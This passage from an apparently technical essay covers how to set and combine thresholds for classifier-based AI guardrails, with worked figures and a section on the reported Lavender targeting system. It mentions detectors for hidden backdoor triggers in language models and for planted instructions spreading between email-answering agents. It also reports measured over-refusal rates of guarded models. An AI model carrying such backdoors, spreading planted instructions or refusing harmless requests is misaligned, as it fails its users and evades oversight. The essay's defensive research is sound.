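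In these studies, the classifiers usually still ranked cases well after the shift, but the cut-off no longer worked. *SpecGuard* (2026) gives a clear example. Its detector looks for hidden triggers in a language model by measuring how often the model accepts words drafted by a smaller model, since a triggered model accepts far fewer. On normal prompts, the average acceptance rate was about 0.83 for maths problems and 0.68 for news summaries. An alarm threshold of 0.75, chosen from the maths results, would therefore flag most of the summaries. Among the summaries, the detector still separated triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUC of 0.874, so setting a separate threshold for each kind of task would recover much of its value.

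### A new classifier behind an old threshold

Gao mentions a separate problem with probes. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so updating that model changes the probe's inputs even if the probe itself stays the same. Other classifiers change more directly, when a vendor or an engineer installs a better version and the rule still compares its scores with the old threshold.

Talukder and Haque (2026) measured this effect in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, using a classifier that decides, at each pause in a conversation, whether a listening assistant should offer a hint. The stakes are low, but the system has the structure of a guardrail with one learned predicate, something like HintNeeded. They trained six models on the same data and, for each one, found the threshold at which it interrupts at 2% of the pauses that need no hint.

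| Model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Needed hints caught there | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 76.8% | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 74.4% | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 69.8% | 0.081 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 69.1% | 0.098 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 65.6% | 0.043 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 55.0% | 0.076 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 3.5. If an engineer replaced Gemma-3-1B with Llama-3.2-1B, which is better at the task, and left the threshold at 0.355, there would be five times as many interruptions, because Llama-3.2-1B reaches 10% false alarms at a threshold of 0.360. The reverse swap would make the assistant fail to give hints it used to give. In the worst combination, Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 points of F1 when it ran at another model's threshold.

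Better calibration would have prevented only some of this. If the old and new classifiers are both calibrated, a score of 0.9 means the same probability from either, and a threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms can stay where it is. A threshold set to limit the false alarm rate has to be reset, because two calibrated classifiers that differ in how well they separate the cases will have different false positive rates at 0.9. RoBERTa-large was the best of the six at ranking but by far the worst calibrated, which matters only if a team's rule treats the scores as probabilities.

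Sometimes the company that owns the rule does not control when the classifier is replaced. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several harm categories, and a verdict on whether to flag the content. OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The model name in the guide's examples ends in "latest", so if a developer copies them and adds a rule such as "block if the violence score is above 0.8", an OpenAI update can suddenly invalidate the threshold.

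A replaced classifier is much easier to deal with than a shift in the cases. The cases haven't changed, so the old labelled ones are still valid. The company can run them through the new version, find the threshold that gives the old false positive rate, and compare the two versions' false negatives before switching. After a shift, it would have to collect and label new cases first.

That only works if the company knows when the version changes. Mozilla.ai's page on its *openai moderation guardrail* shows how to request a dated version, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, instead of the latest one. This keeps the scores for a given text reproducible and lets the company choose when to upgrade, but it doesn't address shifts in what people write. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* notes that its published evaluations used the datasets available at the release on 26 September 2024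 and do not cover more recent ones. A company still using that version in December 2026 therefore needs test results from its own recent traffic.

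## Choosing the threshold that turns a score into a fact

A company can measure how many errors a classifier makes at each threshold by testing it on recent traffic, but it still has to choose a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more misses, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Designers usually either give each kind of error a weight and calculate the threshold from those weights, or limit the false positive rate and accept the resulting misses.

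### Calculating the threshold from costs

Take a predicate such as RequestHarmful, which blocks a request when the guardrail asserts it. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of flagging a harmless request, $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a harmful one, and $p$ the probability that the request is harmful. Flagging the request costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is therefore at least as good when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

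$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also counts the harms or benefits of correct decisions. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the guardrail should block a request that is 97% likely to be harmless.

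With a threshold this low, small errors in the scores matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a true risk of 0.05, but the classifier scores them at 0.01. The guardrail lets them all through, and about 50 are harmful. If a false flag counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 50, the total loss is about 2,500, whereas blocking all 1,000 requests would have led to a loss of about 950. The scores are four percentage points too low, which is less than the average calibration error of most of the guard models described above.

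If the scores rank cases well but are poorly calibrated, Elkan advises finding by experiment the score at which the true risk equals the calculated threshold. That takes many labelled cases when the threshold is low. Among 500 requests with similar scores, about ten would be harmful at a 2% risk and about five at a 1% risk, and chance can easily hide a difference that small.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of a bank approving card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars and refusing a legitimate one costs 20 dollars. Approving a payment of $x$ dollars loses $x$ if it is fraudulent and earns $0.02x$ if it is legitimate. Working through the same comparison, the bank should refuse when

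$$p \ge \frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

This gives a threshold of 0.40 for a payment of 10 dollars, 0.15 for 100 dollars and 0.04 for 1,000 dollars. The exact refund amount is on record, so the refund guardrail could vary its fraud threshold in the same way. With a fixed threshold, it will be too strict on small refunds or too lenient on large ones.

The costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises a well-known set of German loan data that comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should cost the same. The correct figures (a gain of 1 from a good loan, a loss of 5 from a bad one and nothing from a refusal) happen to give the same threshold, a 1/6 chance of default. But if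 the bank counts the profit from a good loan twice, as a gain when it lends and as a loss when it refuses, the threshold rises to 2/7 and the bank makes too many bad loans.

### Limiting the false positive rate

Often nobody can say what a miss costs, but people can agree on how many innocent users a guardrail may inconvenience. The designer then sets a maximum false positive rate and looks for the rule that misses the least within it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the theory in the 1930s. They proved that the best rule ranks cases by the likelihood ratio

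$$\frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)}$$

and flags those above a cut-off. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the predicate is true rises with this ratio, so any score that puts cases in the right order will do, calibrated or not.

This method needs only requests labelled harmless to set the threshold, which helps when attacks are rare. With 1,000 such requests and a limit of 1%, the designer sorts them by score and puts the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score, so that it flags at most ten. ConformalGuard's limit on flagged legitimate emails works in much the same way. The designer still needs harmful examples to find out how many attacks get through.

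That number can be very high if the ranking is poor. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that answer email. It raises an alert when a reply is too similar to the emails the agent has retrieved, because the similarity might mean that an instruction planted in an email is copying itself from agent to agent. Xiao compared the default threshold of 0.5 with one set just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate replies, so that at most three of them would raise an alert.

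| Threshold | Replies that spread the instruction, missed | New legitimate replies flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 8 of 19 | 70 of 192 |
| Set from legitimate replies | 18 of 19 | 15 of 192 |

The new threshold flagged none of the replies Xiao used to set it, but it flagged 7.8% of the new ones, which answered differently worded requests and drew on emails in a different format. It flagged 35.9% of the replies written by a second model. Legitimate replies often quote an email at the user's request, so they can look as suspicious as an attack, and raising the threshold mostly replaced false alerts with misses. The miss rates are rough because there were only 19 harmful replies, all using variants of one trick.

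Xiao also found that the guardrail's published error rates came from interpolating between thresholds instead of counting errors at the threshold in use. For one simple version, the published false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, while a direct count gave 1.5%.

Mislabelled negatives can also make the false-positive limit too strict. Suppose a shop has 10,000 past customers labelled honest, but 200 are fraudsters it never caught, and they have the 200 highest scores. A 1% limit allows 100 flags, so the shop flags only half of these fraudsters and no honest customers, even though the classifier scored every fraudster above every honest customer.

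A threshold set by a limit on false positives also doesn't depend on how common harm is. If attacks become ten times as common, the threshold stays the same and ten times as many get through. A threshold calculated from how bad each kind of error is would flag more requests once the designer had corrected the scores for prevalence, as described in the previous section.

The cost method has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't limit the number of false flags. If 3% of requests are harmful and a calibrated classifier cannot tell which ones, it scores every request at 0.03, and a threshold of 0.02 blocks them all. That is the right decision if a miss is as harmful, relative to a false flag, as the designer stated. A designer who finds it absurd has probably overstated the harm of a miss.

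A designer can usefully check each method against the other. If the limit on false positives leads to a threshold where the true risk is 0.30, the designer is treating a miss as $0.70/0.30$, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false flag. A designer who believes a miss is 50 times as bad should reconsider the limit or look for a better classifier.

### When the predicate is rarely true

A false positive rate of 2% sounds low, but it can still make most flags wrong. Suppose a fraud classifier catches 95% of frauds and flags 2% of honest customers. Here is what happens with 100,000 customers:

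| Share of customers who are fraudsters | Fraudsters flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 950 of 1,000 | 1,980 of 99,000 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 | 4.5% |

When 0.1% of people are fraudsters, catching every one of them without changing the false positive rate would raise the share of correct flags only to 4.8%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

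Computer security has had this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false positive rate reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%.

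Axelsson worried mainly about the person who has to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. It is reassuring that nearly every record without an alarm is innocent, but the same would be true if the detector never went off.

A flag that is right 4.5% of the time can still be worth having. If a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false flag, catching 95 frauds saves as much as 4,750 false flags would cost, and there are only 1,998. A shop might be willing to ask 21 honest customers for a code from their phones to stop one fraudster, but it should not cancel their orders or report them to the police. The 4.5% is also an average across all flagged cases. Those with the highest scores may be mostly frauds and those with the lowest almost all honest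 customers, in which case a higher threshold would do better.

### One predicate in several rules

The same predicate may need different thresholds in different rules. In the refund rule, FraudSuspected pushes towards blocking. Suppose the shop adds a second rule that allows its AI agent to freeze a customer's account if

`FraudSuspected AND RepeatedClaims`

When the action is freezing an account, asserting FraudSuspected makes the guardrail more likely to permit it, so a false positive can wrongly allow the agent to freeze an honest customer's account.

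If refusing an honest customer's refund costs 30 dollars and paying a fraudster costs 70, the refund rule should use a threshold of 0.30. If freezing an honest customer's account costs 180 dollars and leaving a fraudster's account open costs 20, the account-freezing rule should use 0.90. With these thresholds, the shop should withhold the refund from a customer with a calibrated score of 0.60 but leave the account open.

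No single threshold works for both rules. With a threshold of 0.30, the shop could freeze the accounts of people who are 70% likely to be honest, and with 0.90 it could pay refunds to people who are 85% likely to be fraudsters. The simplest solution is to define two predicates, perhaps FraudPossible and FraudLikely, that apply different thresholds to the same score. The names also help whoever writes the next rule, who might otherwise read too much into "suspected".

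Even within one rule, the best threshold for a predicate depends on the other predicates. In an earlier example, paying an impostor cost the shop 90 dollars and turning away an honest customer cost 10, so the threshold for IdentityMatched was 0.90. That calculation assumed the shop pays every impostor whose identity it accepts. If the fraud check stops four in five of them, and rarely stops honest customers, accepting an impostor's identity costs only 18 dollars on average. The right threshold is then $18/(18+10)$, or about 0.64, and a shop that stays at 0.90 turns away honest customers for little benefit.

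The fraud threshold depends on the identity threshold in the same way, so a designer who tunes each one alone will generally miss the best combination. It's better to test combinations on labelled cases and count the whole rule's wrong permissions and wrong blocks. With twenty candidate thresholds per predicate, the number of combinations grows from 400 for two predicates to 3.2 million for five. The combination that does best may have done so partly by luck, so the designer should measure its error rates again on fresh cases.

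### Who should choose

Some people see a threshold as an engineering setting, because software can calculate it once someone has stated the costs. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, includes an example that tunes a threshold to stated gains and costs and cites Elkan's paper.

Others see choosing the threshold as a value judgement, because it depends on how bad each kind of error is. An engineer can measure how often a guardrail blocks harmless requests, but no measurement can establish that missing a harmful request is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, which philosophers of science call inductive risk. On this view, someone with the authority to weigh the harms should choose the threshold and be accountable for it.

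Elkan recommends measuring benefits from the position of whoever makes the decision, such as a bank. When the bank refuses a reliable borrower, it has the same money as before, so it records no loss. The borrower may have lost the chance to buy a house, but an engineer might leave that out, because it enters the calculation only if someone decides to include it.

The value-judgement view seems right about the costs. Leaving the threshold at the default of 0.5 is also a value judgement, since it treats the two errors as equally bad. But the person responsible for the threshold needs the engineer's measurements, because a manager who picks 0.9 because it sounds careful, without knowing the error rates at that threshold, hasn't really weighed the two errors.

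Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, set out a procedure that combines the two. ClinGuard is a guardrail for AI agents that coordinate hospital care, for example by sending a patient's referral to a nursing home. Where possible it uses measurements, such as blood pressure below a fixed level for more than 15 minutes. When it has to interpret text, a classifier may supply the fact, and a confidence below the threshold counts as "unknown". The procedure for setting that threshold has six steps:

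1. Start at 0.9 in shadow mode, in which the guardrail records its verdicts but the system carries out no actions.
2. Collect at least a few hundred cases for each type of task and hospital unit.
3. Have clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample of them, with extra cases from near the threshold. Their disagreements count as a sign that the predicate is poorly defined.
4. Have the named owner of the task weigh unnecessary alerts against misses, choose a threshold and record the reasons.
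5. Put it into use after a review. If staff override the guardrail too often, return the threshold to shadow mode and have clinicians judge cases again.
6. Recalibrate whenever the task's rules, the wider policies or the AI model change.

The owner can move the threshold only within a declared range, and a safety board has to approve the change. Some requirements cannot be adjusted, such as the rule that an unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval. The group also wants every change to be tested on stored cases, and a named person to approve any action that the guardrail newly lets through.

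Independent judgement is the most valuable part, because it gives the owner error rates that don't come from the people who built the rule. A few hundred cases may still be too few. If one case in 500 involves a dangerous error, a sample of 300 will more often than not contain none. Staff also notice unnecessary alerts much more readily than misses, so returning to shadow mode when they complain creates pressure toward fewer alerts. The procedure is still a proposal. Wu and colleagues have not used ClinGuard in live care, and in a bench test it approved none of 674 proposed transactions, partly because the test records lacked required documents.

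### The reported thresholds of Lavender

A much-disputed case from the war in Gaza is a harder test of both views. In *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In a 2023 lecture about a system of this kind, a commander in the intelligence unit 8200 said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and that people make the final decisions.

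According to the officers, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after checking several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and finding that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. One senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

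The Israeli military denies this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and says analysts must independently verify every target.

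The lecture is fairly strong evidence that the military had a system with scores and a threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the tool in the lecture was Lavender or another built on the same technology. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial that the military uses any system to predict who is a terrorist. The evidence on how the military used the scores is weaker. The claim about lower thresholds on quiet days comes from one anonymous officer, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check such reports without access to the systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that Lavender may be a database that fills itself automatically according to criteria people set in advance, which would partly reconcile the denial with the evidence.

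The right threshold depends heavily on which account of the checks is true. A low threshold may be reasonable if an analyst thoroughly investigates everyone the system marks, because a false positive then mainly wastes the analyst's time. But if an officer spends only 20 seconds checking that the target is a man, a false positive can kill a civilian and his family.

If B.'s account is accurate, the army lowered the threshold because it had run out of targets. Neither of the two methods for setting a threshold would justify this, since a shortage of targets doesn't make killing a civilian less bad or raise the limit on false positives. The change makes sense only if the aim is to produce a certain number of targets.

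Lowering the threshold would also have made the accuracy check's 90% figure out of date because, if the ratings work at all, the people added would be less likely to be militants than those already above the threshold. Even at 90%, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people marked by mistake. That is 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so a small rise in the false positive rate could double the number.

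B. also said that the number of people marked depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that under broader definitions the system picked out police officers and civil defence workers. Broadening the definition changes the claim being made, whereas lowering the threshold accepts weaker evidence for the same claim. A rule that receives only "operative: true" cannot distinguish between these changes.

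If the reports are right, they are a strong argument against letting officers under pressure change a threshold without having to justify it. But naming an accountable owner would not have been enough. By the officers' account, the army authorised the system and wanted more targets, so an owner in the same chain of command might have approved a lower threshold. Independent adjudication and a fixed range for the threshold that the owner cannot override, both of which ClinGuard requires, would have been stronger constraints.

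Records alone could make matters worse. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A documented threshold could add to that appearance if nobody outside the army can find out how many of the people who scored above it were civilians.

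## How errors combine inside a rule

A rule with several learned predicates can compare each score with its own threshold and then apply the logic to the true-or-false results, as the ethical governor does. It can also apply the logic to the scores themselves and compare only the final score with a threshold, as PL-Guard does.

Thresholding each score before combining them is simple and easy to check by hand, but it discards how far each score was from its threshold. Suppose an action needs five predicates to be true, each with a threshold of 0.90, and that the scores are calibrated and the predicates independent. If all five scores are 0.91, the rule permits the action, although the chance that all five predicates are true is only about 62%. If four scores are 0.99 and the fifth is 0.89, the rule blocks the action, although that chance is about 85%.

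Carrying the probabilities through the rule ranks these two cases correctly. This requires calibrated scores, as the earlier example of customers A and B showed, and the designer has to specify how the predicates are related. A rule that thresholds first doesn't require the designer to specify this relationship, but its error rates depend on it just as much.

### AND, OR and NOT

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that predicates A and B are true in a given case.

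| | If A and B are independent | Whatever their relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A AND B | $pq$ | between $\max(0,\, p+q-1)$ and $\min(p, q)$ |
| A OR B | $1-(1-p)(1-q)$ | between $\max(p, q)$ and $\min(1,\, p+q)$ |
| NOT A | $1-p$ | $1-p$ |

A and B are independent if learning whether A is true would not change the probability of B. The ranges in the last column are the Fréchet bounds, which hold whether or not A and B are independent.

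A rule might require two facts, each with a probability of 0.95. If the facts are independent, both are true with probability 0.9025. That probability falls to 0.90 if they are never false in the same case, and rises to 0.95 if they are always false together. Independence makes little difference with two facts this likely, but it matters more as a rule requires more facts. With twenty such facts, the probability that all are true is 0.36 if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95 if they are not.

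Calibration error widens the range further. If both scores may be 0.05 too high, each true probability may be as low as 0.90, and the lower bound falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

OR has the opposite problem, because small probabilities pile up. Ten possible violations at 0.07 each give

$$1 - 0.93^{10} = 0.52$$

so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the response even though no single violation is at all likely. That may be correct. If the ten scores are calibrated and the violations are independent, the response really does break some rule about half the time. But if the classifier gives 0.07 to things that are true once in a thousand cases, the real figure is about 1%. The Fréchet bounds for the same ten scores are 0.07 and 0.70, which is not much help.

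### Probabilistic logic shields

Before PL-Guard, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) applied safety rules to probabilities in simulated games. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, covers agents that learn by trial and error. A conventional shield rejects any action that its rules class as unsafe, so it needs yes-or-no facts. Their shield uses ProbLog to reason directly from uncertain sensor readings.

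In their driving example, there is an obstacle ahead with a probability of 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with a probability of 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with a probability of $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The shield does not forbid it. It multiplies the agent's probability $\pi(a)$ of taking each action $a$ by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales:

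$$\pi^+(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,P(\text{safe} \mid a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,P(\text{safe} \mid b)}$$

Suppose the agent would accelerate half the time and every other action were perfectly safe. This shield would lower the chance of accelerating from 0.50 to $0.14/0.64$, or about 0.22. It makes a dangerous action less likely but doesn't rule it out, which is a weaker guarantee than most people expect from a guardrail.

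ProbLog treats its basic facts as independent. To find the probability of a conclusion, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations of true and false facts that imply the conclusion. This correctly handles rules that share a fact. Suppose one violation requires A and C, another requires B and C, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Both violations require C, and the probability that A or B is true is 0.75, so the probability of at least one violation is $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$. Each violation has a probability of 0.1, and applying the OR formula to those two results would give 0.19 because it treats the violations as independent.

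Yang and colleagues compared their probabilistic method with a conventional shield in three simple games. The conventional shield has to round the sensor readings, so a 0.4 chance of fire in the next square becomes "no fire". With noisy sensors, the probabilistic method led to 24.5% fewer safety violations, and the group concludes that rounding is harmful. But much of the gain probably came from other differences in how the two methods train the agent, because the advantage was 25.7% with perfect sensors, which leave nothing to round. The noisy sensors were also more than 99% accurate, so there was little uncertainty to carry through the rules.

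### Weighted rules in R²-Guard

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applies probabilistic rules to guardrails for language models. Existing classifiers give each prompt a score for "unsafe" and one for each category of harm, such as "self-harm" and "self-harm/instructions". The rules connect these labels, so that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm, and self-harm counts as unsafe. Each rule has a weight $w_j$ that sets how much influence it has.

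R²-Guard gives every combination $\mu$ of true and false labels the value

$$F(\mu) = \prod_i P_i(\mu_i) \times \exp\Big(\sum_{j:\ \mu \text{ obeys rule } j} w_j\Big)$$

where $P_i(\mu_i)$ is the score for label $i$ if $\mu$ makes it true, and one minus the score otherwise. The product treats the scores as independent, and the exponential then favours combinations that obey the rules. The probability of "unsafe" is the share of the total value that belongs to combinations in which "unsafe" is true.

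Suppose a prompt scores 0.8 for self-harm and 0.5 for unsafe, and the only rule is that self-harm implies unsafe, with a weight of 1.1. Only the combination "self-harm but safe" breaks the rule, and its value is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The weight roughly triples the combined value of the other three combinations, from 0.6 to 1.8. The two combinations with "unsafe" true make up 1.5 of that, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.5 to $1.5/2.2 = 0.68$. In Kang and Li's example, it rises from 0.48 to 0.63.

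The increase is justified only if the original score for "unsafe" had not already taken the self-harm into account. The classifiers read the same prompt, so R²-Guard may be counting some of the evidence twice. That would make the score inaccurate as a probability but would not necessarily worsen the ranking of prompts, which is mainly what Kang and Li measured. On six datasets, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 on AUPRC, a measure of how well a score ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones (1 is perfect). Taking the highest category score from the same classifiers gave 0.816, so the rules improved the ranking.

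At a threshold of 0.5, R²-Guard also caught an average of 98.7% of harmful prompts in a test that included several jailbreak methods, compared with 74.7% for the highest score. All the prompts in that test were harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have caught 100%.

### PL-Guard

Chatterji and colleagues released PL-Guard in August 2026. It uses a 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft, to draft a response. The same model then scores each predicate by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", as described earlier, and ProbLog applies the rules.

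The main version has 16 predicates. Eight rules define unsafe compliance, in which the model helps with something harmful, and five define over-refusal, in which it turns down a harmless request. Each rule joins one fact about the request to one about the response:

`unsafe_cyber_steps :- prompt_cyber_abuse, response_steps`

There is a violation if the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack and the response gives steps for it. PL-Guard first checks the strongest rule for unsafe compliance. If that rule's probability is above 0.5, the model refuses or rewrites the response. If not, and the probability of the strongest rule for over-refusal is above 0.5, the model answers helpfully. Otherwise, the model keeps the draft response.

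Chatterji and colleagues publish the scores for two prompts, a question about how to blow up a balloon, which the model had refused to answer, and a request for someone else's official record. Each conclusion requires two facts, so ProbLog multiplies their probabilities. The Fréchet bounds show how much the results depend on assuming the facts are independent.

| Prompt | Conclusion | Scores | Product | Fréchet bounds |
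| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balloon | over-refusal | refused 0.867, benign context 0.621 | 0.538 | 0.488 to 0.621 |
| Official record | unsafe compliance | harmful request 0.060, harmful response 0.107 | 0.006 | 0 to 0.060 |
| Official record | over-refusal | refused 0.531, benign context 0.469 | 0.249 | 0 to 0.469 |

(ProbLog's figure for the balloon was 0.539, presumably because the published scores are rounded.)

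PL-Guard correctly overrode the model's refusal to answer the balloon question, but only narrowly. The bounds lie on both sides of 0.5, so the decision depended on treating the two facts as independent. Models refuse benign requests less often than harmful ones, so a refusal and a benign context probably occur together less often than independence implies. A calculation that accounted for this might have left the refusal in place.

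No assumption about dependence could have changed the result for the official-record prompt, because its harmful-request score of 0.060 limited the probability of unsafe compliance to at most 0.060. The final response directed the user to the relevant government office. The benchmark labels this prompt unsafe, but Chatterji and colleagues reasonably point out that sending someone to an authorised channel is arguably safe. They suggest adding predicates for third-party records and for whether the user has authorisation.

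They use the highest probability among the rules because of the accumulation problem. Their most detailed policy has 14 rules for unsafe compliance, and if each had an independent 0.05 probability of being violated, the probability of at least one violation would be 0.51. But this maximum is also the Fréchet lower bound for OR. Using it assumes that the violations overlap as much as possible, which is the least cautious assumption for a guardrail that looks for harm. NEUPRO, the robot system that learns its predicates through rules, similarly replaces OR with a smoothed maximum.

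This is defensible when low scores are mostly noise. If the scores were calibrated, it would let through some responses that more likely than not break a rule. Chatterji and colleagues say their scores are not calibrated and propose testing temperature scaling and separate calibration for high-risk predicates.

The test described earlier used XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe prompts and safe ones that can sound dangerous. Chatterji and colleagues also compared PL-Guard with putting the policy in the model's prompt, and with using Phi-3 as a judge that reads the whole policy and gives a verdict on the draft.

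| | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Whether PL-Guard is better than the judge depends on how much of the traffic is unsafe. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and these rates stayed the same, PL-Guard would prevent between five and six more harmful answers than the judge per 10,000 requests and cause about 910 more needless refusals. It would be the better choice only if a harmful answer were at least 166 times as bad as a needless refusal.

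The experiment also doesn't show whether carrying probabilities through the rules helped, because Chatterji and colleagues did not test the same rules with each predicate thresholded first. They tried a policy with only four predicates, which gave 2.0% unsafe compliance and 16.4% over-refusal. Increasing the number of predicates from four to 16 changed the outcome for about eight of the 450 prompts, and increasing it to 24 changed neither rate. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking the model a few separate questions.

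### What a product of imperfect scores can guarantee

Ruchkin and colleagues studied monitors that each score one condition of a robot's safety proof, such as whether the robot starts in a suitable position or moves as its model predicts. Multiplying the scores $M_1$ and $M_2$ gives an estimate of the probability that both conditions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, hold.

Suppose that neither monitor's score is ever off by more than $e_1$ or $e_2$. The group proves that when the product is $x$, and $x$ is larger than both errors,

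$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \mid M_1M_2 = x) \ge (x - e_1)(x - e_2)$$

If each score can be off by up to 0.05 and the product of the two scores is 0.90, the guaranteed probability that both conditions hold is $0.85^2$, or about 0.72. It is this low because the proof uses only the fact that neither score can be smaller than the product. A designer who keeps the separate scores can get a higher guarantee. If both scores are 0.95, the true probabilities are at least 0.90, and under the same independence assumptions both conditions hold with probability at least 0.81.

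The group also bounds the average calibration error (ECE) of the product by

$$\sqrt{\text{Var}(M_1)\,\text{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2$$

or by $4e_1e_2$ if that is larger. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is $0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025$, or about 0.14. It requires the further assumption that knowing the product does not make either score more variable.

These results assume that the two conditions are independent once the product is known, and that each monitor already contains everything the product could reveal about its own condition. The second assumption is easy to overlook and can fail badly. Suppose 1,000 customers of the refund shop have an identity score of 0.95, and 950 of them are genuine, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 of them also have a score of 0.95 for being free of fraud. All 50 impostors could be among those 100, because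 a skilled impostor does well on both checks. Only half of the 100 would then be genuine, so both the product of 0.9025 and the Fréchet lower bound of 0.90 would be far too high. The Fréchet bounds allow for any relationship between the predicates, but the input probabilities must be right for customers with that *pair* of scores.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the product in two simulations. In one, an underpowered car had to get up a hill in time. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline at a safe distance, with a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin. The table shows how well each method predicted whether the vehicle would succeed. The largest overestimate is the CCE described in the section on calibration.

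| | Car: ECE | Car: AUC | Car: largest overestimate | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: AUC | Underwater: largest overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor 1 alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.796 | 0.316 |
| Monitor 2 alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.659 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.821 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.784 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.821 | −0.044 |
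| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.829 | 0.143 |

The product of the two monitors' scores clearly beat either monitor alone, but in the worst range of scores it still overestimated the chance of success by 18 percentage points. Squaring the product as a crude safety margin removed the overestimate for the underwater vehicle but hardly helped the car. The car's overconfident scores were mostly above 0.9, where squaring changes little. Logistic regression fits a formula to both scores, so it can learn how they are related. Its largest overestimate was smaller than the product's in both cases, but it needs data that records both scores and the true state of the conditions together.

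The group leaves other kinds of dependence to future work. It also says that assuming independence is conservative unless the conditions share a cause of failure. For an AND, this seems backwards. When two conditions share a cause of failure, both are true more often than the product of their probabilities implies, so the product is too low, which is the safe direction.

### Errors with a common cause

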